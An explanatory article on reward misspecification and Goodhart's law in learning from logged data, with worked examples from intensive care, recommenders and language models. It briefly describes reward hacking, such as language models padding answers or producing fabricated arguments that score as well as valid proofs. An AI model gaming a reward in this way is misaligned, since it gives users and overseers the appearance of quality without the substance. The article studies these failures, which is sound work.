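# Reward misspecification and Goodhart's law in learning from observational logs

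## What is learned from logs, and what is a proxy reward?

Offline learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making decisions from a fixed record of past decisions, without trying any decisions itself. Hospitals, video services and online shops all keep such records. A hospital's records, for example, show which patient got which drug and what happened next. The program needs a score for each outcome, called the reward, and it searches for the rule that earns the most reward. But records seldom contain the thing people care about most. An intensive-care database has a blood-pressure reading for nearly every hour and often nothing on how the patient was living a year later. Designers therefore reward a proxy, which is something in the record that stands in for what they care about. A program that optimizes the proxy strongly enough can do badly, or do harm,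 by the standard the designers had in mind.

A proxy reward is misspecified when it ranks some decision rules differently from the real goal. Goodhart's law, which began as an economist's remark about monetary policy, is the broader observation that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure.

### What a log contains

A log is a list of entries, each containing a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The state is everything the record-keeper stored about the situation. For example, intensive-care treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, include intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. In a log of these treatments, the state may consist of a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results. The action is the pair of doses the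 doctor chose, and the next state holds the same measurements a few hours later. The reward is often missing from the original record, so the designers compute it afterwards from the measurements they have.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, treat the log as a set of such transitions:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})\}$$

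where $t$ counts the decisions. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The policy that chose the logged actions is the behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$. In a hospital it is a blend of many doctors' habits, and nobody wrote it down. On a video platform it is usually an earlier version of the recommendation software, so the company may know its probabilities exactly.

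The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$H$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three successive rewards of 1 are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The expectation averages over everything that could happen if $\pi$ made all the decisions. Chance enters through the policy's choices and through the world's response, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A new policy changes the choices but not how a patient in a given state responds to a given dose, provided the state includes everything relevant. A log can therefore be informative about a policy that nobody has ever followed.

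Many algorithms work through the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a simple consistency rule:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

with $s'$ drawn from $T$ and $a'$ from $\pi$. An algorithm can start with a rough guess at $Q$ and adjust it, entry by entry, until the two sides roughly agree.

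In a contextual bandit problem, an action does not affect later states. For example, a news site picks one headline for a visitor, records whether she clicks, and then turns to the next, unrelated visitor. Since there is no next state, the log contains only the state, action and reward, $(s, a, r)$, and the value of a policy is its average immediate reward. In reinforcement learning, each action helps determine the state in which the next decision is made. The fluid a patient receives this morning, for instance, limits what a doctor can safely give tonight. The choice between the two framings already shapes the reward. A recommender that treats every recommendation as a separate one-step problem leaves out whether today's choice brings the viewer back next week.

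### Learning without a second try

In online reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a reward, updates its policy and acts again. If it overrates an action, it will tend to take that action, receive less reward than predicted and lower its estimate. Offline reinforcement learning removes this loop. As Levine and colleagues describe it, the program trains on a fixed dataset collected beforehand, and the policy is used only after training ends. The program therefore can't correct an overrated estimate by trying the action during training.

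People accept this limitation mostly for practical reasons. Trial and error is expensive with robots and dangerous with patients or cars. Levine and colleagues add a more ambitious reason: other kinds of machine learning have improved by training on ever larger existing datasets, and offline methods might let decision-making programs do the same.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) explain that the usual methods of judging a new treatment policy from old records rely on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. Such matches become rarer with each additional decision in a patient's history. Gottesman and colleagues expect learning from records to be most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

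### The goal and its stand-in

The true goal is what the designers want, whether or not anything in the log measures it. The proxy reward is the measurable quantity that the learner maximises instead.

In the sepsis example, suppose the goal is survival and the proxy is blood pressure. Dangerously low pressure is a sign of severe sepsis, so a program rewarded for every reading in the normal range will often choose sensible treatments. But vasopressors raise blood pressure whether or not the patient is recovering. Gottesman and colleagues warn that rewarding only blood-pressure targets may lead to excessive vasopressor doses and long-term harm. They foresee this failure but do not report a case of it. Survival is also an imperfect measure if it means only leaving hospital alive, since treatment also affects the patient's quality of life after recovery.

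A video platform might want satisfied viewers but use viewing time as the reward. People generally watch more of what they like, but they also keep watching when a video delays the answer its title promised, or when they are tired and the next video starts automatically. The log records all of this viewing time in the same way. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the online environment and current business practices make problems like this worse.

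Write $r_*$ for the true reward and $\tilde r$ for the proxy, and let $J_*(\pi)$ and $\tilde J(\pi)$ be a policy's value under each. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey concerned with language models and their relatives, speak of reward misspecification whenever the proxy fails to preserve the ordering that the true objective induces. Applied to policies, this means that some pair $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ exists for which

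$$\tilde J(\pi_1) > \tilde J(\pi_2) \quad \text{but} \quad J_*(\pi_1) < J_*(\pi_2)$$

The definition is based on how the proxy ranks policies because the learner picks the policy ranked highest. A proxy that always equals twice the true reward has the wrong value almost everywhere but does no harm, since the best policy still ranks first. Another proxy may match the true reward in nearly every logged case and still rank a terrible policy first.

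Designers knowingly use imperfect proxies because the goal itself is hard to measure. The outcome may arrive late. Survival is known only at the end of a stay that involved dozens of decisions, and that single result gives little indication of which dose helped, whereas a blood-pressure reading follows each dose within minutes. The outcome may also be rare. A side effect that affects one patient in a thousand will appear about four times in a log of 4,000 patients. Or it may go unrecorded, as when a patient dies at home after discharge or a viewer regrets a wasted evening.

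Other goals are hard to quantify at all. Gottesman and colleagues argue that designing rewards requires clinicians' input, and note that even short-term targets for sepsis treatment remain hard to establish. For language models, Wang and colleagues note that true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe, and that a quality such as truthfulness has no simple algorithmic definition.

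### Three errors that look alike

A policy learned from a log can perform worse than its designers expected for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Three errors need to be distinguished, because fixing one may not fix the others.

The error described so far is the *wrong reward*. The learner may perfectly predict how every action affects blood pressure and still choose badly, because an action that improves blood pressure may not improve survival.

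*Confounding* is a mistake about what an action causes. A confounder is a factor that influenced both the logged action and its outcome. In an example from Gottesman and colleagues, severely ill sepsis patients may receive fluids earlier than healthier ones but still fare worse, because they were sicker to begin with. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a log covers 200 patients, half of them severely ill, and the reward is a normal blood pressure by the next morning.

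| Patients reaching normal pressure | Early fluids | Later fluids |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All patients | 59 of 100 (59%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Early fluids help in both groups but seem harmful across all patients, because doctors gave them mostly to the severely ill. A learner can correct for this if its log records severity. Weighting the two groups equally, since they are the same size, puts early fluids ahead by 72.5% to 65%. Without severity in the log, the learner has only the bottom row, and a million more patients treated in the same way would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong answer. Gottesman and colleagues add that the adjustment, already difficult for a single decision, becomes significantly harder for a sequence of decisions.

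*Extrapolation* is a guess about actions that the log contains few or no examples of. The support of a log is the set of situations and actions that occur in it with more than zero probability. Suppose no doctor in the log gave more than a moderate dose of vasopressor, and blood pressure rose steadily with dose up to that level. A straight line fitted to those doses predicts a very good result at three times the highest dose given. That dose is outside the log's support, so the learner has no data that could contradict the prediction.

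The problem grows when decisions come in sequence. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of a state from the available action with the highest estimated value, even if nobody took that action in the logs. One overrated action therefore inflates the estimates for all the states that lead to it. A new policy also brings about situations that differ from the logged ones, a shift that Levine and colleagues count among the central challenges of offline learning. The flexible neural networks used in modern systems generally make these problems worse.

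If a patient dies after the triple dose, the death alone does not show which error occurred. The dose may have failed to raise the pressure as predicted, which is an extrapolation error. Or it may have raised the pressure as predicted and still injured the patient, which means the reward was wrong.

In principle, a wrong reward is a separate problem from confounding and extrapolation. If a hospital assigned doses at random over a wide range, its log would be free of confounding and require little extrapolation, but the reward would still be wrong. Recording the true goal in every log entry would fix the reward, but not confounding or extrapolation. Even an online learner that could experiment freely would observe only proxy rewards. Its experiments would correct mistakes about how actions affect blood pressure, but they would reveal a bad proxy only if someone also checked whether patients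 survived.

### The gap as a sum

Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the learner's estimate, from the log, of a policy's proxy value. The distance between that estimate and the policy's true value splits in two:

$$\hat J(\pi) - J_*(\pi) = \underbrace{\left[\hat J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi)\right]}_{\text{estimation gap}} + \underbrace{\left[\tilde J(\pi) - J_*(\pi)\right]}_{\text{proxy gap}}$$

The equation holds by simple arithmetic, since $\tilde J(\pi)$ appears once with each sign. Confounding and extrapolation feed the estimation gap, along with the ordinary chance error of a finite sample. The wrong reward feeds the proxy gap. (Wang and colleagues define their own proxy gap for single outputs and with the opposite sign, as true reward minus proxy.)

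Suppose a platform puts viewing time and satisfaction on a common scale from 0 to 100. The learner predicts that a new policy will score 80 on viewing time. In use, the policy scores 65 on viewing time and, according to a careful survey, 40 on satisfaction. The prediction is therefore 40 points higher than satisfaction. The estimation gap, between predicted and actual viewing time, accounts for 15 of those points, which is the most that better statistics could have removed. The proxy gap, between actual viewing time and satisfaction, accounts for the other 25.

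The same limit applies to off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would perform using a log that another policy produced. When the log contains only proxy rewards, even a perfect evaluation returns $\tilde J(\pi)$, which is 65 here. Pessimism, which assigns low estimated values to actions that the log covers poorly, also targets the estimation gap.

The two gaps can have opposite signs and cancel when added, so a prediction can match the true value even when both are large. Subtracting one value from another also requires a common scale. To subtract a survival rate from a pressure in millimetres of mercury, someone must first decide how much survival a millimetre is worth, and that decision is part of specifying the reward.

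### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and they chose the quantity of money as an intermediate target because it was easier to manage. Each country tended to pick the measure of money whose relationship with nominal national income had been steadiest until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

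The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls the episode in *Goodhart's law* (2018), reposted on a central-banking blog. He noticed that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he proposed that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to Goodhart's law. Goodhart meant the law as a humorous, throwaway line, and says that it rested on limited observation without deeper analysis.

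The British figures are better evidence that the relationship broke down than that targeting caused the breakdown. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England study, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The predictions for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, were too low in nine of the ten quarters, and significantly so in eight. Hacche attributes the failure chiefly to the banking reform of 1971, after which banks began to compete for large deposits. A change in rules can break a statistical relationship whether or not anyone has made it a target.

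In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated Goodhart's law in the form most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal:

- *Regressional*: because the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, choosing the highest scores also means choosing the largest errors in the proxy's favour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts its players on height alone.
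- *Extremal*: strong selection on the proxy leads into conditions unlike those in which anyone observed its relationship with the goal. Wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit, so a link between measured wind and damage that held in ordinary weather fails in a storm.
- *Causal*: proxy and goal move together without the proxy producing the goal, so that acting on the proxy can leave the goal unchanged. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but a language model that learns to write at length produces longer answers that are no better.
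- *Adversarial*: other people, with aims of their own, respond to the measure. British officials in colonial India are supposed to have paid a bounty for dead cobras, whereupon some people bred cobras to collect it.

Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the original law does not seem to have been about the regressional variant, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. The objection is fair as history. Goodhart explained the law by how people behave. Those under control change their behaviour to meet the target, and authorities that have set a target have an incentive to show success. But nobody reacts to a program while it is learning from a fixed log, so the adversarial variant can do damage only once the policy is in use and people have noticed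 what it rewards. The statistical and causal variants can do damage during training.

The variants of Goodhart's law apply both to the proxy gap and to the gap between the estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ and the proxy value that the policy would actually earn, so one round of optimisation can widen both. A learner that maximises the estimate will favour policies whose values are overestimated by chance. It may also move towards actions outside the support of the logs, where the fitted relationship no longer holds, or mistake a confounded association for a causal effect. *Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

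El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

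## How can raising a proxy lower the real goal?

Suppose the designers know exactly how every action changes the world, so the estimation gap is zero and only the proxy gap remains. Even then, if their learner maximises a proxy, the true goal may improve for a while and then get worse while the proxy keeps rising.

### When the slack runs out

A care team, for example, might have 10 units of effort to divide between keeping a patient's vital signs stable ($a$) and avoiding side effects ($b$). Effort on each has diminishing returns, so we can model the goal as $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$. The proxy includes only stability, $\sqrt{a}$. The team starts by spending one unit on each and leaving eight unused.

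| Stability, $a$ | Avoiding side effects, $b$ | Proxy, $\sqrt{a}$ | Goal, $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.24 | 3.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 3.08 | 3.79 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

While some effort is still unused, adding effort to stability takes none away from avoiding side effects, so the proxy and the goal rise together. At $a=9$ all the effort is in use, and any more for stability has to come from avoiding side effects. At that point stability returns about 0.17 per unit of effort and avoiding side effects returns 0.5. Moving the last unit to stability raises the proxy by 0.16 and lowers the goal by 0.84. The best division is five units each, which gives a goal value of 4.47, but a learner that maximises $\sqrt{a}$ keeps adding effort to stability past that point.

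Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove in a general model that raising a proxy can lower the real goal. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but each one uses up a shared resource, and each has a minimum value. The optimiser keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its maximum.

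Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Pushing an omitted attribute to its floor need not be disastrous. In the effort example, the goal still ends at 3.16, above its starting value of 2. A second theorem requires two more conditions for the goal to become arbitrarily bad. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low floor. The effort example fails this second condition because $\sqrt{b}$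 cannot fall below zero. Suppose instead that the goal is $\sqrt{a}+b$ and that $b$ can go negative, because side effects can always get worse. At $a=100$ and $b=-90$, the proxy is 10 and the goal is −80.

The important quantity at each moment is sensitivity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's term for how much utility changes when one more unit of the resource goes to an attribute. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and some further technical conditions are met, the first condition of the second theorem holds. They illustrate the result with a model of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four go into the proxy, total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

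One remedy in the model is to hold the omitted attributes constant. With $b$ fixed at 1, the team stops at $a=9$ and keeps its goal value of 4. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard with a large and unknown set of attributes. Their other remedy is for people to watch the results and revise the proxy at regular intervals, before the optimiser has moved too far. That requires feedback on the optimiser's effects on the world, and a learner trained only on a log provides no such feedback until its policy is in use.

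*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates reward design to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can only partly observe. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite-dimensional evaluation must under-invest in the dimensions of quality that the evaluation omits.

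Wang and colleagues propose a "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" for language models. A single score has to summarise many qualities, so very different outputs can earn the same score. When a valid proof and a fabricated argument score equally well, training favours whichever is easier to produce. The hypothesis is a way of organising known failures, not a theorem.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

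The effort example relied on diminishing returns. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a geometric argument to show that sequential decision problems can produce the same rise and fall without diminishing returns.

The argument begins by describing a policy by how often it does each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for every state and action, the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less:

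$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

The value of the policy is then a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted visits always add up to 10. If a policy has 6 discounted visits to an action with reward 1 and 4 to an action with reward 2, its value is 14. Changing the rewards changes how much each visit adds to this policy's value, but not how often it takes each action.

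Each policy is now a point in space, with one coordinate for every pair of state and action. Visits cannot be negative, their total is fixed, and a policy can only act in a state as often as it gets there. The points that satisfy these constraints correspond to policies, and they form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies, and the polytope is two-dimensional.

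Since value is a weighted sum, every reward function corresponds to the direction in this space in which value rises fastest. Karwowski and colleagues compare two rewards by the angle between their directions, after discarding any component that no change of policy could affect. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If it is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

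Steepest ascent always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest. Starting from inside the polytope, it first moves straight along the proxy's direction, which raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along the face to keep raising the proxy.

The true reward can start to fall when the path turns at a boundary of the polytope. For example, if the polytope were a walled field, the proxy might rise fastest due north and the true reward 40 degrees east of north. Each metre north would then add 1 to the proxy and cos 40° = 0.77 to the true reward. When a slanting wall blocks the way north, the only route that still raises the proxy runs along the wall, 70 degrees west of north. Each metre along it adds cos 70° = 0.34 to the proxy. But this route is 110 degrees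 away from the true reward's direction, so each metre lowers the true reward by 0.34 (cos 110° = −0.34).

If the true reward had pointed only 10 degrees east of north, it would have kept rising along the wall, by 0.17 per metre. The true reward falls only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the wall, which is 20 degrees here.

A high-dimensional polytope has many faces, and each turn brings a new risk that the goal will fall. This risk grows along the path. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases under steepest ascent, so later stretches of the path are closer to a right angle with the proxy. A small disagreement between proxy and goal is then enough to make the goal fall. Practical learning algorithms follow steepest ascent only roughly, but Karwowski and colleagues expect most of them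 to behave similarly.

A small angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a fall in the true reward less likely but does not limit its size. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, or try to reach the terminal goal, which the designers want. Trying for the terminal goal involves long waits in an ordinary state. The proxy gives a large reward, $M$, at the terminal goal and mistakenly gives $M/20$ for each step at the instrumental goal. Suppose that the agent can reach the terminal goal only once in 100 steps and that waiting earns nothing. Trying for the terminal goal then earns an average of $M/100$ per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns five times as much. The set of achievable visit frequencies is nearly flat, so a slight change in the reward's direction can move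 the optimum from one corner of the set to a distant one.

### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is in small artificial problems whose rules the optimiser knew completely. Some were gridworlds, where an agent crosses a square grid one step at a time, sometimes with a cliff along the bottom edge. Others had random transitions between 2 to 512 states, or were shaped like a branching tree. For each problem, they drew two reward functions at random. They used the first as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. They then raised the optimisation pressure in steps, from nearly random behaviour towards the best policy for the proxy.

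The experiments produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of them, the final true reward was lower than at some weaker level of optimisation. In a separate set of random problems, larger angles correlated modestly with larger drops (0.29). Adding states made no significant difference.

The 19.3% figure is evidence that the effect is common but not universal. It is not an estimate of how often the effect occurs in hospitals or on video platforms, where designers choose proxies deliberately and the environments are far larger. A deliberately chosen proxy might be closer to the goal than a random blend, or it might leave out the same important attribute everywhere.

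### Stopping before the fall

The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose the designers do not know the true reward but are confident that its angle to the proxy is at most $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some reward within that angle falls during a step from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ exactly when

$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1}) - \tilde J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert \tilde r_{\text{proj}} \rVert$$

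The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance between the two policies. On the right, $\tilde r_{\text{proj}}$ is the part of the proxy reward that a change of policy can affect, and the bars denote its length. The rule is to stop before the first step that satisfies the inequality.

In the walled field, the length is 1 and the gain along the wall is 0.34 per metre. If the designers allow for an angle of 40 degrees, the threshold is sin 40° = 0.64, and the learner stops at the wall because the gain is below the threshold. If they can rule out angles above 10 degrees, the threshold falls to 0.17 and the learner continues along the wall.

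To apply the rule, the designers need the occupancy measures of the policies, which depend on how the environment responds to actions. They also need the bound $\theta$, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from expert judgements or another expensive evaluation of the true reward. If the real angle is larger than $\theta$, the policy may in the worst case do as badly as it would have without the rule.

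With the correct angle, early stopping prevented the fall in every experiment. It also lost a good deal of true reward, because it stops as soon as any candidate within the angle would fall, even if most others would still rise. The average loss was about 10% in the random problems, about 20% in the trees and 44% in the gridworlds with a cliff. Losses varied widely. The median in the random problems was only about 0.1%, and in some runs early stopping improved the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly when avoiding the fall is essential.

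### Is any proxy completely safe?

A designer might hope for a proxy that is simpler than the true reward and never conflicts with it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable when they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the two rewards are unhackable, even if one treats two policies as equal and the other does not.

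Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no plan with a higher proxy score cleans fewer rooms.

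The guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing, and another always cleans the kitchen. The first scores higher on the proxy, 0.5 to 0, but cleans only half a room on average, while the second cleans a whole one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If we consider all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so cannot guide the choice of policy. This is because, when two rewards point in different directions, some small move from any point in the interior of the polytope raises one and lowers the other.

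The proof still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets contain policies whose action probabilities can vary slightly in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. But a designer who cannot write down the true reward may have no way to recognise such a proxy. For infinite sets whose policies cannot vary freely, such a proxy exists in some of their examples but not in others, and they leave the general question open.

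The safety gained by restricting the set of policies depends on which policies remain. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. Switching between these two policies therefore can't raise the repaired proxy while lowering the true reward, but the proof doesn't cover any other policy.

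Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is very strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive. A policy that would cure a disease but scores badly on a dishwashing proxy makes the pair hackable, even though it doesn't matter if training on dishwashing misses that policy. Hackability also doesn't mean that optimisation will find a harmful policy. The proxies in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments were almost certainly hackable, except for any that matched the true reward, yet in about four-fifths of the experiments the true reward never fell. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, designers must limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

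### Selecting the largest errors

Optimisation can also mean scoring many candidate policies and keeping those with the highest proxy values. The result then depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

Let each policy have a goal value $G$ and a proxy value $P = G + E$, where $E$ is the error. The error here is a fixed property of the policy, such as the extra viewing time it gets from misleading titles. Measuring the proxy more precisely would not make it smaller. Suppose that $G$ and $E$ are independent and that both have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with mean zero and variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. Then $P$ has variance $\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2$, and its covariance with $G$ is $\sigma_G^2$. Define

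$$k = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

The covariance between $G - kP$ and $P$ is $\sigma_G^2 - k(\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2) = 0$. For jointly Gaussian quantities, zero covariance means independence, so learning $P$ reveals nothing about $G - kP$, which averages zero. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid P = p] = kp = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, p$$

If the goal and the proxy's error have equal variance, a policy with a proxy value of 4 has an expected goal value of only 2. This shortfall is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Selecting a policy with a higher proxy value still raises the expected goal value, but by less than the proxy suggests.

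The proxy becomes less useful for choosing among the best candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in the Gaussian case, the correlation between proxy and goal within the top group falls extremely slowly towards zero as the group gets smaller. If the standard deviation of the errors is a quarter of the goal's, the safe limit by their rough formula is about the best one in 3,000.

The result changes when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a Gaussian. As a crude example, suppose 10,000 policies have goal values that follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy measures the goal perfectly, except that a glitch adds 100 to the scores of ten policies picked at random. The average goal value is about 1.7 for the best 1,000 policies by proxy and about 2.4 for the best 100. Selecting only the best ten picks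 out exactly the glitched policies, whose expected goal value is 0.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting policies with a high proxy score can lose all its benefit as the selection threshold rises. This happens when the proxy's errors are independent of the goal and have heavy tails, and the goal's own tails are sufficiently lighter. The expected goal among policies above the threshold then returns to the overall average. If the errors instead have light enough tails and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without bound.

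The effect of optimising a proxy depends on how heavy the tail of its error is relative to the goal's. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, and that the weak and then the strong form of Goodhart's law set in as the error's tail gets relatively heavier. For errors with very heavy tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang report that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may justify selecting no more strictly than the top 49%. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

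Kwa and colleagues tested whether real proxies have such errors by examining two reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers. The scores looked roughly Gaussian in two of three tests and were ambiguous in the third, which suggests light tails. They caution that the errors are probably not independent of the goal and that future reward models may differ.

If the proxy's errors are not independent of the real goal, they can do serious harm even without heavy tails, because they may be concentrated where the goal is worst. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats training language models on human feedback as reweighting their possible outputs, and argues that this can amplify a misspecified reward. The reweighting multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\beta \tilde r}$, where $\tilde r$ is the output's proxy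 reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

In an invented example, a model can give three answers. The useless answer has quality 0 and proxy reward 0, and appears 50% of the time. The good answer has quality 1 and proxy reward 1, and appears 49.9% of the time. The harmful answer has quality −10 and proxy reward 2, and appears 0.1% of the time. Before optimisation, the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.78, which would look respectable in most validation studies.

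| Strength, $\beta$ | Average proxy reward | Average quality | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 1.08 | −0.08 | 9.7% |
| 6 | 1.45 | −3.91 | 44.6% |

Each unit of strength multiplies the ratio of harmful to good answers by about 2.7. Quality therefore falls later when the harmful answer is rare, but it still falls.

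## Why can the log hide the failure?

In the last example, the harmful answer was so rare before optimisation that the correlation of 0.78 between proxy and quality did not reveal it. A log can also hide the harm done by an action that doctors took hundreds of times, as two invented examples from intensive care show. One has correct estimates but a wrong reward, and the other has the right reward but a wrong estimate.

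Designers usually check a learned model by training it on part of the log and testing its predictions on the rest. But in a medical log, for example, the same doctors treated the patients in both parts, and the same variables are missing from both. The model's predictions can therefore be accurate throughout the log and still be a poor guide to how a new policy would perform.

### A good proxy and a harmful dose

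Suppose a log covers 1,000 patients with low blood pressure. Doctors gave 800 of them a low dose of a vasopressor and 200 a high dose, regardless of how ill each patient was, so the two groups are comparable. The goal is survival, and the proxy is reaching a target blood pressure.

| Dose | Target pressure | Patients | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reached | 400 | 360 | 90% |
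| Low | Not reached | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| High | Reached | 180 | 135 | 75% |
| High | Not reached | 20 | 10 | 50% |

To check the proxy, a designer would probably compare survival between patients who reached the target pressure and patients who did not. Of the 580 who reached it, 495 (85.3%) survived, compared with 290 (69.0%) of the 420 who did not. Patients who reached the target also survived more often within each dose. By this test, target pressure is a good proxy for survival.

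Half of the low-dose patients reached the target pressure, compared with 90% of the high-dose patients, so the learner recommends the high dose for everyone. This raises the share of patients at target from 58% under current practice to 90%. A designer who forecast survival from pressure alone would expect 83.7% of patients to survive, applying the 85.3% rate to those who reach the target and the 69.0% rate to the rest.

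Only 145 of the 200 high-dose patients (72.5%) survived, compared with 78.5% of patients under current practice. The new policy would therefore result in 60 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

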